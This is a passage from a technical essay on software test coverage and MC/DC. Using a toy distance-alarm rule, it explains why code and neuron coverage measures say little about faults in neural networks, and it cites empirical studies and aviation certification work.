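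Coverage should also never fall when someone adds a test, because otherwise a team could improve its figure by deleting tests. The formula guarantees this, since a new test can't undo a goal that the suite has already met. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) uses a score that can fall when a test is added. The score is the share of planted faults that a suite detects, counting only faults in code the suite runs. Suppose a suite runs code with 10 planted faults and detects 8, which is 80%. A new test runs code with 10 more and detects 2. The suite now detects 10 out of 20, so its score drops to 50% even though it finds more faults. Such a score can be useful in research, but it would be a bad target for a project.

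Finally, the order of the tests shouldn't matter, or two teams with identical tests could report different figures. The formula treats the suite as a set, which has no order, but earlier tests could still affect how the program behaves in later ones. *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria* assumes that tests are repeatable and that earlier tests have no such effect. An alarm that stays on until someone resets it would break this assumption, because (0, 0) would give different results before and after (4, 0). Testers therefore return the program to the same starting state before each test.

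These properties apply to any new criterion, including those researchers have since proposed for neural networks. They make a coverage figure consistent and hard to manipulate, but a criterion can have all of them and still be poor at finding faults, as statement coverage is.

### What full coverage can miss

A coverage report can't reveal a missing requirement, because the tool can only list code that exists. R13 leaves out wheelchair users, and R15 has a similar omission. If mud covers both sensors and they freeze at the same reading, the alarm stays off even though the car has no information about the road ahead.

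Coverage can also miss a wrong constant. If the programmer typed 3 instead of 2 in both comparisons, all three tests in the table would still pass and MC/DC would be complete. Any threshold from 0 up to just under 4 would pass. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to check whether x is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the code used 500 instead.

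The remedy is to test near the limit. Hayhurst et al. and NASA both recommend one value just below it, one exactly at it and one just above it. For R15, these could be differences of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 metres in each direction. T4 did part of this for R12 by testing a distance of exactly 20 metres. The tester chose that value because it appears in the requirement, and MC/DC would not have required it.

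Tests are more likely to reveal mistakes in the logic itself. Hayhurst and Veerhusen examined which of these mistakes tests with full MC/DC would catch. Such tests usually detect an "and" in place of an "or". They also usually detect a wrong condition, such as "P and R" instead of "P and Q". Of the eight possible sets of tests for "P and Q", six reveal the mistake through a wrong output and a seventh through a gap in the coverage. The eighth, in which Q and R always have the same value, misses it.

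MC/DC tests catch misplaced brackets less predictably. P and (Q or R) differs from (P and Q) or R only when P is false and R is true. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found four tests that achieve full MC/DC for both versions without trying that combination, so a program with the brackets in the wrong place would pass all four.

The figure also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. R15 written as |x1 − x2| > 2 has only one condition, so two tests are enough for MC/DC. That change is probably harmless, because there is no longer a separate Q to mistype. But Hayhurst and colleagues describe a kind of rewriting that loses something. Suppose the alarm should sound only while the system is switched on. The programmer could write this as a single decision:

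alarm if (P or Q) and on

MC/DC for this version needs four tests, including one with the readings (0, 4) and the system on. Alternatively, the programmer could split it into two lines:

disagree = P or Q

alarm = disagree and on

Now three tests are enough: (4, 0) with the system on, (0, 4) with it off, and (0, 0) with it on. They give each line full MC/DC, but a higher x2 doesn't raise the alarm in any of them. Both versions of the program behave the same, but this one needs less testing to reach full MC/DC.

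Two tools may report different coverage for the same code and tests. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) ran a set of trial programs through three commercial coverage tools and found anomalies in all three. They also describe long-running disputes in the aviation industry about the exact meanings of decision coverage and MC/DC.

Perhaps the most obvious weakness is that a coverage tool doesn't check whether anyone looked at the output. A test that runs the alarm rule and ignores the result counts as much as one that compares the result with R15. The guidance on DO-178B therefore counts code as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), Zhang and Mesbah found that in Java programs the number of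 assertions, the statements that check outputs, correlates strongly with a test suite's ability to detect faults.

### Whether higher coverage means finding more faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested the relationship between coverage and fault detection on five large Java projects, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They used a tool to generate thousands of copies of each program, called mutants, each with a small change such as an altered constant or a removed call. A suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, 1,000 for each suite size in each project. Sizes ranged from 3 tests to 3,000 where a project had enough. For each suite, they measured coverage in three ways and recorded the share of mutants it detected.

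Across suites of different sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and mutants detected ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures put the suites in the same order. But larger suites usually run more code and detect more mutants, so the correlation might only reflect size. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. The type of coverage made little difference.

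Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a target. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may increase costs without necessarily improving quality. Their experiment supports this only weakly. It measured a criterion that requires every combination of conditions, rather than MC/DC itself, and even the developers' complete suites achieved only 9% to 70% of it. Some earlier studies had found that the benefit appears only at very high coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes accept that they could have missed such an effect, but reply that most developers never reach that level. Developers of level A software do reach it, and they also investigate every gap, which nobody did for the random suites.

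Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference. They compared complete test suites from many Java projects and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite detects.

Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes joined Chen and others in trying to explain the conflict. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) argues that researchers shouldn't fix the size of random suites. Developers add a test because something is still untested, not to reach a set number of tests, so coverage and suite size grow together. If a coverage target helps developers find more faults by leading them to write more tests, comparing suites of the same size removes much of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure.

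They also object that when a study measures whether suites detect one particular fault, and nearly all of them do, even a perfect relationship gives a low correlation. In one of their examples, 91% of the random suites detected the fault, and the highest possible correlation was 0.56. This objection applies mainly to studies of individual faults, and less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each suite detected. The objection about fixed sizes applies to both kinds of study.

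Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment with 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it increased coverage. On average, the resulting suites detected more faults than random suites of the same size. But when they removed tests from suites that detected a fault, keeping coverage the same, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it. Coverage therefore seems to be a good guide for adding tests but a poor one for removing them. Reaching maximum coverage is also a weak reason on its own to stop adding tests, because further tests chosen to detect mutants found more faults.

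Other evidence from real faults is mixed but fairly positive. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises work by Kochhar and colleagues, who used the development history of two large systems. They found that coverage correlated moderately with fault detection in one system and strongly in the other.

The most recent replication uses tests written by language models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected more than 100,000 tests from 11 models, most released in 2025. The tests were for 318 pieces of Java code, each with a faulty and a corrected version. When the models worked from the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher coverage also detected more of the real faults. For decision coverage (which they call branch coverage), the correlation across models was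 0.86, although it came from only 13 model settings. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, they found little sign that suite size explained the results.

When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage barely predicted whether their tests would find the fault. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a function should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. The faulty version returned "not equal" for the same three letters in two formats. A model given this version wrote a test that expected "not equal", so the test passed even though it ran the faulty line. Given the corrected version, the same model wrote a test that expected "equal", which would have exposed the fault. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but human testers can make it too.

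## Why the reasoning behind code coverage breaks down for a neural network

Coverage helps with hand-written code because the structure of the code reflects a programmer's decisions. Somebody wrote condition Q to deal with a high second reading, so if Q was never true during testing, the team can go back to R15. A coverage tool will also produce a percentage for a neural network, but there are four reasons to think it means very little. Nearly every input runs the same lines. Nobody can trace a weight or a neuron to a requirement, so nobody can diagnose a gap in coverage. The important faults are in the data, the training and the weights. Activating a neuron once reveals little about what happens at its other values. There are good objections to all four reasons, and they are easier to judge by trying them on a small network.

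### The alarm rule as a network

R15 requires an alarm exactly when two distance readings, x1 and x2, differ by more than 2 metres. A network can implement this with two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the input and the output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − 1)

alarm if h1 + h2 − 1 > 0

If x1 is higher by d metres, and d is more than 1, then h1 is d − 1, h2 is 0, and the score on the left of the last line is d − 2. The score is above zero exactly when d is more than 2, as R15 requires. If the other reading is higher by d metres, h1 and h2 swap values and the score is the same. If the readings are within a metre of each other, both neurons output 0 and the score is −1.

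Now suppose that training gave h1 a weight of 0.2 instead of 1:

alarm if 0.2 × h1 + h2 − 1 > 0

When x1 is higher, 0.2 × (d − 1) now has to exceed 1, so the alarm sounds only when the difference is more than 6 metres.

| Readings (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Correct score | Faulty score | R15 requires | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | No alarm | No alarm |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Alarm | Alarm |
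| (4, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | Alarm | No alarm |

A tester who tries only (2, 0) and (0, 4) runs every line of the faulty network and gets both outcomes of its final decision. That decision has a single condition, so MC/DC is also complete. Both tests pass, so the tester doesn't find the fault. If the tester had run the same two tests on the hand-written rule, "P or Q", the coverage report would have shown that P was never true, and the tester would have added (4, 0).

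This comparison is a little too kind to hand-written code. A programmer could have typed 6 instead of 2 in the first comparison:

alarm if x1 − x2 > 6 or x2 − x1 > 2

This rule behaves exactly like the faulty network. The tests (0, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 4) achieve full MC/DC for it, and all three pass. Coverage can therefore miss the fault in either version, but a reviewer who compares the hand-written rule with R15 will see a 6 where there should be a 2. The number 2 doesn't appear even in the correct network, because the limit for a high x1 is 1 + 1/w metres, where w is the weight on h1. A weight of 1 gives 2 metres, and a weight of 0.2 gives 6 metres. A reviewer could work this out for two neurons, but nobody can do it for the million parameters of the pedestrian network, and no requirement gives a number to compare the result with.

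Coverage was always one of several checks on hand-written code, and people caught many of the mistakes it missed by reading the code. People mostly can't read a neural network this way, so verification would have to rely more on coverage than it did for hand-written code.

Tests near the limit in R15 would also catch the planted fault. At (2.1, 0), the faulty network gives no alarm although the difference is more than 2 metres. But the tester gets that input from the requirement and could not have found it from any coverage report on the network.

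### Randomness is a side issue

A neural network can be as deterministic as ordinary code. The faulty alarm network, for instance, fails at (4, 0) every time. Engineers sometimes still attribute the difficulty to neural networks being nondeterministic. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer come close to this explanation when they contrast the "deterministic testing" that aviation standards assume with the "probabilistic outputs" of machine learning, but they add that these outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable".

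*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) describes a tool for finding errors in neural networks. If small variations between runs give the same input different coverage, the tool stores the input twice.

Testers can also measure coverage of hand-written code that behaves randomly. Suppose a program waits for a random time before it resends a lost message. A tester can fix the random numbers, run the program, and trace every line to a requirement. The alarm network already gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but its weights come from training rather than from someone trying to implement R15. Repeatability makes a network more convenient to test, but it doesn't make the weights easier to understand.

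### Nearly every input runs the same lines

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. They measured code coverage (here, the share of lines of Python code that ran) and neuron coverage (the share of neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold for at least one input).

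| Task | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Classifying photographs | 100% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 100% | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 100% | 10% to 28.6% |

For most of the networks, a single random input achieved 100% code coverage, so a team that used code coverage to decide when to stop testing could stop after one image.

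Odena and Goodfellow explain that a basic neural network is a series of matrix multiplications (the weighted sums for a whole layer at once), each followed by a simple operation on every result. The underlying software may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrix, which is the same for every picture. The software can therefore run the same lines and take the same branches for two pictures, but produce very different outputs.

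The experiment is convincing about code coverage, but the table can't establish Pei and colleagues' further conclusion that neuron coverage is a "significantly better metric". The neuron coverage figures are low partly because Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counted a neuron only above 0.75. A lower threshold would have given higher figures. A measure also isn't good just because it is hard to satisfy. For example, the share of all possible pictures that a team has tested would be far lower than 0.3%, but it would be useless as a target. To judge neuron coverage, researchers have to compare it with the faults that tests find.

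Counting lines of Python is the weakest form of code coverage, and it ignores the compiled libraries that do most of the arithmetic. Decision coverage of those libraries would probably be well below 100% after ten inputs. But if Odena and Goodfellow are right about the branches, many of the untested ones would handle matrices of other sizes, and testing them would not show the team how well the network handles pedestrians.

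In some networks, the input does affect which parts run. Some large language models, for example, send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tester could count the sub-networks that the tests reach, but a varied set of texts would probably reach nearly all of them quickly, and each one contains too many weights to treat as a single checklist item.

Coverage is also uninformative for plenty of hand-written code, so the first premise isn't enough by itself. A formula that smooths a series of sensor readings may run all of its lines every time, and |x1 − x2| > 2 is a single line. But engineers can derive such formulas, check them by hand and compare them with a requirement, which they can't do with a trained network.

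Aviation engineers have drawn practical conclusions from the first premise. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, use the term "coverage issue" for the problem that a team can achieve the structural coverage DO-178C requires without showing how well the tests exercised the network. For this reason, *Runway Sign Classifier* leaves statement coverage of the network's source code out of the study, although DO-178C requires statement coverage for the level C software it deals with.

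### A gap that nobody can diagnose

When a coverage report for hand-written code shows a gap, the team finds out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Suppose one neuron in the pedestrian network, number 47, outputs zero for all 10,000 test pictures. It might respond to wheelchairs, which don't appear in the test set. It might respond to something that no requirement mentions, or it might be left over from early training and do nothing useful. To choose between these explanations, the team would have to work out the neuron's role from its 10,000 weights.

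Training adjusts a neural network's weights automatically. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that it is practically impossible to match the resulting weights to particular functions of the network, and they call this the "traceability issue".

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain what a team loses without links between requirements and code. In ordinary software, a trace may be just a comment above a function with the number of a requirement. Writing it makes an engineer think about why the function is there. If no requirement fits, the function may be unnecessary or even harmful, and if a requirement has no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it. For a neural network, a training program could automatically link each weight to the pictures that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this idea because a reviewer looking at both still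 wouldn't understand the connection.

Aravantinos and Diehl also argue that the difficulty comes more from the tasks given to neural networks than from the networks themselves. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" down into requirements precise enough to program from, they could write the program by hand. They use a network because they have tried this and failed. If this argument is right, better tools for understanding neurons would solve only part of the problem, because a team could learn exactly what a neuron responds to and still have no detailed requirement to compare it with.

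Pei and colleagues are more optimistic about neurons. They cite research suggesting that each neuron tends to pick out a specific feature of the input, and they tested a related idea on a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. On average, about 84 neurons were active for each picture. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two pictures of different digits. So the active neurons reflect what is in the picture. But more than half of those active for one digit were also active for a different one, so this result falls far short of linking individual neurons to requirements.

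In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) proposed that developers link individual neurons to the conditions that activate them, to replace the links between requirements and code. When they tried this on a network that suggests lane changes and acceleration on a motorway, they found that existing techniques could only partly establish these links. One reason to expect difficulty, given in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), is that developers can't force a neuron to have a particular meaning and can only look for one after training.

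Researchers have since become much better at finding recognisable concepts inside networks, especially language models, which somewhat weakens the second premise. But these concepts are often patterns across many neurons, so finding them doesn't help a team whose report lists neurons individually.

Aravantinos and Diehl suggest keeping other records instead. A "domain coverage model" would divide a broad requirement, such as recognising obstacles in a city, into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and engineers would link every training picture to a part. They would also link each version of the network to the previous one and record how much better it performed. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers could cheat by presenting their final version as their first. Still, if no pictures are linked to roundabouts, anyone can see what is missing and photograph some. A tool that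 measures coverage of the network's code would never report this gap, because the gap is in the data.

### Faults without a faulty line

A fault in hand-written code usually has a location. The programmer who typed x2 − x2 made a mistake in one expression, and correcting it solves the problem. The planted fault in the alarm network looks similar, because it seems to be in the weight of 0.2. But 0.2 isn't wrong in itself. Suppose the first neuron were

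h1 = ReLU(5 × (x1 − x2 − 1))

An engineer could repair the faulty network by changing the weight of 0.2 to 1, or by multiplying everything inside h1 by 5, which would make h1's output five times as large and 0.2 the correct weight. Both repairs produce the same behaviour, so the fault is a mismatch between weights, and blaming any one of them is arbitrary. In the pedestrian network, thousands of weights may contribute to a single wrong answer.

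The original cause may be the choice of training examples rather than the network. Suppose that no training example had x1 higher by more than 2 metres but no more than 6. The faulty network would then classify every training example correctly, and an engineer who searched the code for the mistake would not find it.

As Aravantinos and Diehl put it, training changes the values in memory, not the code. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, say that a network's code contains no information about how it makes decisions. For example, Pei and colleagues found a steering network that correctly turned left for one picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same picture. There was no separate code for dark pictures that the tester had neglected to run.

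In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues regard such failures as a different kind of bug from those in traditional software. Their main case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. The repair also differs. Rather than correct a line of code, Pei and colleagues added the failures they had found to the training data and retrained the networks, which could change any of the weights. Accuracy improved by up to 3%.

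The third premise also affects the search for unintended functions. In the hand-written alarm rule, MC/DC exposed the leftover condition x1 = 999 because it was a separate item that the tests had never made true. If a network had learned to raise the alarm at 999, that behaviour would come from the same weights as everything else, and the coverage report would have no extra item to list. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* lists identifying behaviours added during training as an unsolved problem.

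Data can also cause errors in hand-written software, and aviation already has rules for this. DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a file that changes what software does without changing its executable code, such as a configuration table. If a network's weights counted as such a file, a team could apply existing rules to them. Dmitriev and colleagues decided against this because the standard would require the team to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a small table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

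They are probably right, but size is only part of the reason. In a table of speed limits, each entry has its own meaning, so a reviewer can check one limit without considering the others. A table with a million entries would take a long time to check, but somebody could do it. By contrast, the weight of 0.2 is correct or incorrect only in combination with the weights inside h1.

### Active once, or active enough

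The table for the alarm network also illustrates the fourth premise. The first neuron, h1, outputs 1 for the readings (2, 0) and 3 for (4, 0). It is active both times, but the fault matters only for (4, 0). A measure that counts h1 as covered as soon as it outputs more than zero would count it as covered after a test with (2, 0) alone.

Sekhon and Fleming found the same thing in a real network, a small one that recognises handwritten digits. Two inputs were enough to activate every neuron, because most of its neurons are active for most inputs. Their search then found many more inputs that seemed to produce wrong answers. They compared several networks and counted any disagreement as an error. They acknowledge that this method misjudges some inputs, so the exact number of errors is uncertain, but 100% neuron coverage was clearly not a reason to stop testing.

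Running a line of code once doesn't show that it works for other values, so it is unclear why anyone should expect activating a neuron once to show more.

In a conventional program, one test represents a group of inputs that have the same correct answer. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, the conditions in a program describe scenarios that follow from a natural division of the inputs. When a programmer writes x1 − x2 > 2, for example, all the inputs that make it true are supposed to trigger an alarm. One test is a very small sample of that group, so testers add more tests near the limit.

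The inputs that activate h1 aren't such a group. The neuron is active whenever x1 is more than 1 metre higher than x2, so the group includes (2, 0), where the alarm should stay off, and (4, 0), where it should sound. A pass on one is weak evidence about the other, even though either input counts as covering the neuron. Researchers have proposed measures that make the groups smaller by dividing a neuron's range of outputs into intervals. But unless the divisions happen to fall where the correct answer changes, each group can still contain inputs that need different answers.

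### Each ReLU as a branch

There is a reasonable argument that a neural network has a great many branches that depend on the input, contrary to the assumption so far that it has hardly any. A programmer could write ReLU as an if-statement, with one branch for negative inputs and another for positive ones. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) treats ReLU this way and builds more general if-then-else statements out of several neurons.

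On this view, an input's activation pattern, the list of which neurons are active, corresponds to a path through a program. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that any ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree in which each pattern is one path from top to bottom. Once the pattern is fixed, the rest of the computation is a weighted sum. If this is correct, the 100% coverage in Pei and colleagues' experiment results only from how programmers write ReLU. They use a built-in maximum function, so the tool counts one line instead of two branches, and the obvious remedy is to count both branches.

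The mathematics is correct, but a team still has to decide what to count. It could require each neuron to be active in at least one test and inactive in at least one other. That makes 2n goals for n neurons, which is manageable. In the faulty alarm network, (2, 0) activates h1 but not h2, and (0, 4) does the opposite. These two tests meet all four goals without revealing the fault.

Alternatively, the team could require the tests to cover every activation pattern. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) draws the same comparison with program paths, and concludes that covering all patterns is intractable because practical networks have too many neurons. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the 100 hidden neurons of the pedestrian network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural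 Networks*, worked with networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

Cheng and colleagues use this exponential growth to argue that MC/DC is intractable for ReLU networks, while a network with a smooth activation function needs only one test because it has no branches. The claim about ReLU networks seems too strong, because MC/DC doesn't require a test for every combination of branches. If every ReLU is a decision with one condition, MC/DC requires no more than the 2n goals, though finding inputs that achieve them may be hard. The team has to choose between goals for single neurons, which are often easy to achieve but not very informative, and goals for whole patterns, which may be impossible to achieve.

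The figure of 2ⁿ is also an upper limit, and the true number can be much smaller. In the alarm network, h1 and h2 can't both be active, just as P and Q can't both be true, so only three of the four patterns are possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of patterns in networks with random weights. When there are more neurons than inputs, they estimate that it is at most about

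(number of neurons)^k ÷ k!

where k is the number of inputs and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. They also trained networks and counted the patterns on flat slices through the space of possible inputs. The number changed little during training, even when they gave the networks random data to memorise.

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so the formula gives about 20 billion patterns instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that ran a million tests per second could try one input for each pattern in under six hours. This makes path coverage less absurd, but the team would still have to find an input for every pattern and know the correct output for each input.

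Hanin and Rolnick's limit doesn't help with pictures, because it goes back to 2ⁿ when a network has more inputs than neurons, and the pedestrian network has 10,000 inputs and only 100 hidden neurons. If such a network has one hidden layer and randomly chosen weights, all 2ⁿ patterns occur when the inputs can be any numbers. Real camera pictures would produce far fewer patterns, but nobody knows which ones, so the team wouldn't have a finite list to tick off.

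Even complete path coverage wouldn't find the planted fault. Adding (0, 0) to the two earlier tests covers the third possible pattern, in which neither neuron is active. The team has then tested every path, and every test has passed, since the faulty network correctly gives no alarm for (0, 0). The readings (4, 0) follow the same path as (2, 0).

Hanin and Rolnick's work does suggest one way to learn more from testing each path. All inputs with the same pattern form a region without dents or holes, on which the network computes a single linear function. So if two inputs in a region both raise the alarm, every input on the straight line between them does too. If the tester had compared scores as well as alarms, (2, 0) would have been enough to reveal the fault, because the faulty network's score is −0.8 and the correct score is 0. But R15 only specifies when the alarm should sound. The tester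 could find out the correct score only from a correct network, and a team that had one wouldn't need to test the faulty one.

ReLU branches also occur in different places from a programmer's branches. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* points out that the two branches of a ReLU must agree where it switches, so the output can't jump there. In the alarm network, the neurons switch when the readings differ by 1 metre, but R15 mentions nothing that happens at that difference, since the alarm should start at 2 metres. Tests just above and below the limit in a hand-written condition are valuable because programmers often make mistakes there, but tests around the switching point of h1 would all correctly give no alarm.

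Treating ReLUs as branches therefore satisfies only the first of the four premises. It gives the tool something to count that varies between inputs, but a tester still can't tell which requirement an unused branch belongs to, and running one input through the branch reveals little about the other inputs that follow it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise considers both conventional coverage and its neural versions insufficient when the failures that matter are in the whole system's behaviour. A car braking too late for a pedestrian is one such failure.

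### Where code coverage still applies

A product that uses a neural network also contains a lot of ordinary software, and the reasons for measuring code coverage still apply fully to that software. Dmitriev and colleagues say that DO-178C applies without modification to the conventional components of such a system, including the operating system and hardware drivers.

Before a picture reaches the pedestrian network, for example, a program may crop it and, if it is too dark, brighten it. If all the test pictures come from daytime, the coverage report will show that the brightening code never ran. The team can trace this code to a requirement about driving at night and add the missing tests. The team also learns that nobody has tested the network on night pictures, which it could not have learned from the network's own coverage figure.

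Code coverage also makes sense for the inference engine, the program that carries out the network's arithmetic in the finished product. Suppose the engine processes numbers in blocks of eight and has separate code for any left over. The pedestrian network has 10,000 inputs, which divide evenly by eight, so no picture will ever run the leftover code for the first layer. The team can test that code with a layer of a different size, or record that this product doesn't need it. Unlike a pedestrian detector, the engine has a precise requirement, because anyone can calculate what a weighted sum should be.

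Tests that cover all of the engine's code can still miss rare numerical errors. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit-recognition network with a deliberately bad formula for the loss. It classified 98% of the validation pictures correctly, and no picture in the whole dataset caused a numerical error. Their tool then altered pictures at random, keeping those that produced unfamiliar activations, and quickly found some for which the calculation had no valid result. The same formula can work for thousands of pictures and fail on the next, so the engine also needs tests with extreme values.

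Teams also need to check that the network still behaves as trained once it is installed in the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on much more limited aircraft hardware, which can introduce small differences. Existing software and hardware standards still apply at this stage. But testing each part separately isn't enough to show that the installed network matches the trained one, so the team has to compare them after putting the parts together.

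Finally, testers can apply MC/DC to the code that acts on the network's answer. Suppose the car brakes if the detector has reported a pedestrian in three consecutive pictures and the speed is above 10 km/h. This hand-written decision has two conditions, so three tests are enough for MC/DC. The tester doesn't need the network, because a simple substitute can report "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" on demand.

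Teams should report coverage of this ordinary software separately from coverage of the code that runs the network. If a product has 20,000 lines of code and only 200 of them run the network, a combined figure of 98% would almost entirely reflect the other 19,800. Someone who saw only that figure could easily assume that the tests had examined pedestrian recognition as thoroughly as the decision to brake.

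## Coverage measures built for neurons

Nearly every picture runs the same lines of a network's code, so researchers have tried counting neuron activations, which vary from picture to picture. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, found 89 relevant papers in a search from October 2017 to April 2025. Most of the measures turn activations into a list of goals and report the share the tests meet, much as a code coverage tool does with statements or conditions. They differ in what they count as a goal, and nearly all have settings the tester must choose.

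### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the simplest measure, neuron coverage. With t as the threshold, the formula is:

neuron coverage = neurons with an activation above t in at least one test ÷ all neurons

(The formula printed in their paper has the symbol for "all tests" where "at least one test" belongs, but their algorithm needs only one.)

Neuron coverage imitates statement coverage. Pei and colleagues compare a neuron to a statement because both take earlier results and pass on a new one. To show why their measure is needed, they describe a network that distinguishes cars from faces and has one neuron for "red" and another for "nose". Ordinary test pictures seldom activate both, so testers may not notice that the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. But neuron coverage wouldn't reveal this gap, because it counts neurons one at a time. A red car and an ordinary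 face would cover both neurons without activating them together.

The comparison with statements works best at a threshold of zero, because a neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, just as a statement that never runs has no effect on the result. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that at a higher threshold, an uncovered neuron can still influence the answer.

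A threshold of zero makes full coverage easy, though. In the faulty alarm network, the tests (2, 0) and (0, 4) achieve 100% neuron coverage of the hidden layer, and both pass. At a threshold of 2, the same tests achieve only 50%, because h1 never gets above 1. The tester could then get back to 100% by adding either (4, 0), which reveals the fault, or (8, 0), which doesn't.

R15 does not specify which threshold is correct, and the choice matters just as much in larger networks. Yuan and colleagues studied ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. At a threshold of 0.2, the training images alone covered every neuron, so no test could raise coverage further.

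### Ranges, extremes and the most active neurons

A threshold divides a neuron's activations into only two groups. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five finer measures. For three of them, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. *DeepGauge* treats outputs within this range as the neuron's main function and outputs outside it as corner cases.

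To measure k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached ÷ (k × number of neurons)

For the next three measures in the table, coverage is also the number of goals met divided by the total. The last measure is only a count. The results are for LeNet-4, a 148-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, run on its 10,000 ordinary test pictures.

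| Measure | What the tester counts | Total | Settings tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections that a test reaches | k × neurons | k = 1,000; 10,000 | 70.4%; 39.7% |
| Boundary coverage | Ends of a range that a test goes beyond | 2 × neurons | Range as recorded; widened by 0.5σ; by σ | 9.1%; 0.7%; 0.3% |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that exceed their upper limit | Neurons | As for boundary coverage | 13.5%; 1.4%; 0.7% |
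| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for some test | Neurons | k = 1; 2; 3 | 62.2%; 79.1%; 85.1% |
| Top-k patterns | Different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers | None | k = 1; 2; 3 | 787; 6,190; 9,301 |

Here σ is the standard deviation of a neuron's outputs on the training data. Widening the range by σ/2 at each end reduced boundary coverage from 9.1% to 0.7% for the same network and pictures.

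Dividing the range into sections resembles a common practice in ordinary testing, where testers split an input's possible values into groups and try each group. It can work well. Suppose that x1 was at most 11 metres higher than x2 in the alarm network's training data, so h1 ranged from 0 to 10. With k = 5, one section runs from 2 to 4, which means x1 is 3 to 5 metres higher than x2. The faulty network misses the alarm for every such pair of readings, so any suite with full coverage must include a test that fails. With k = 2, however, the tests (2, 0) and (8, 0) cover both sections of h1's range, and both tests pass.

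The guarantee for k = 5 depends on h1 having a very simple role. In the pedestrian network, pictures of all kinds could produce values in the same section of one neuron's range, and the network could classify most of them correctly.

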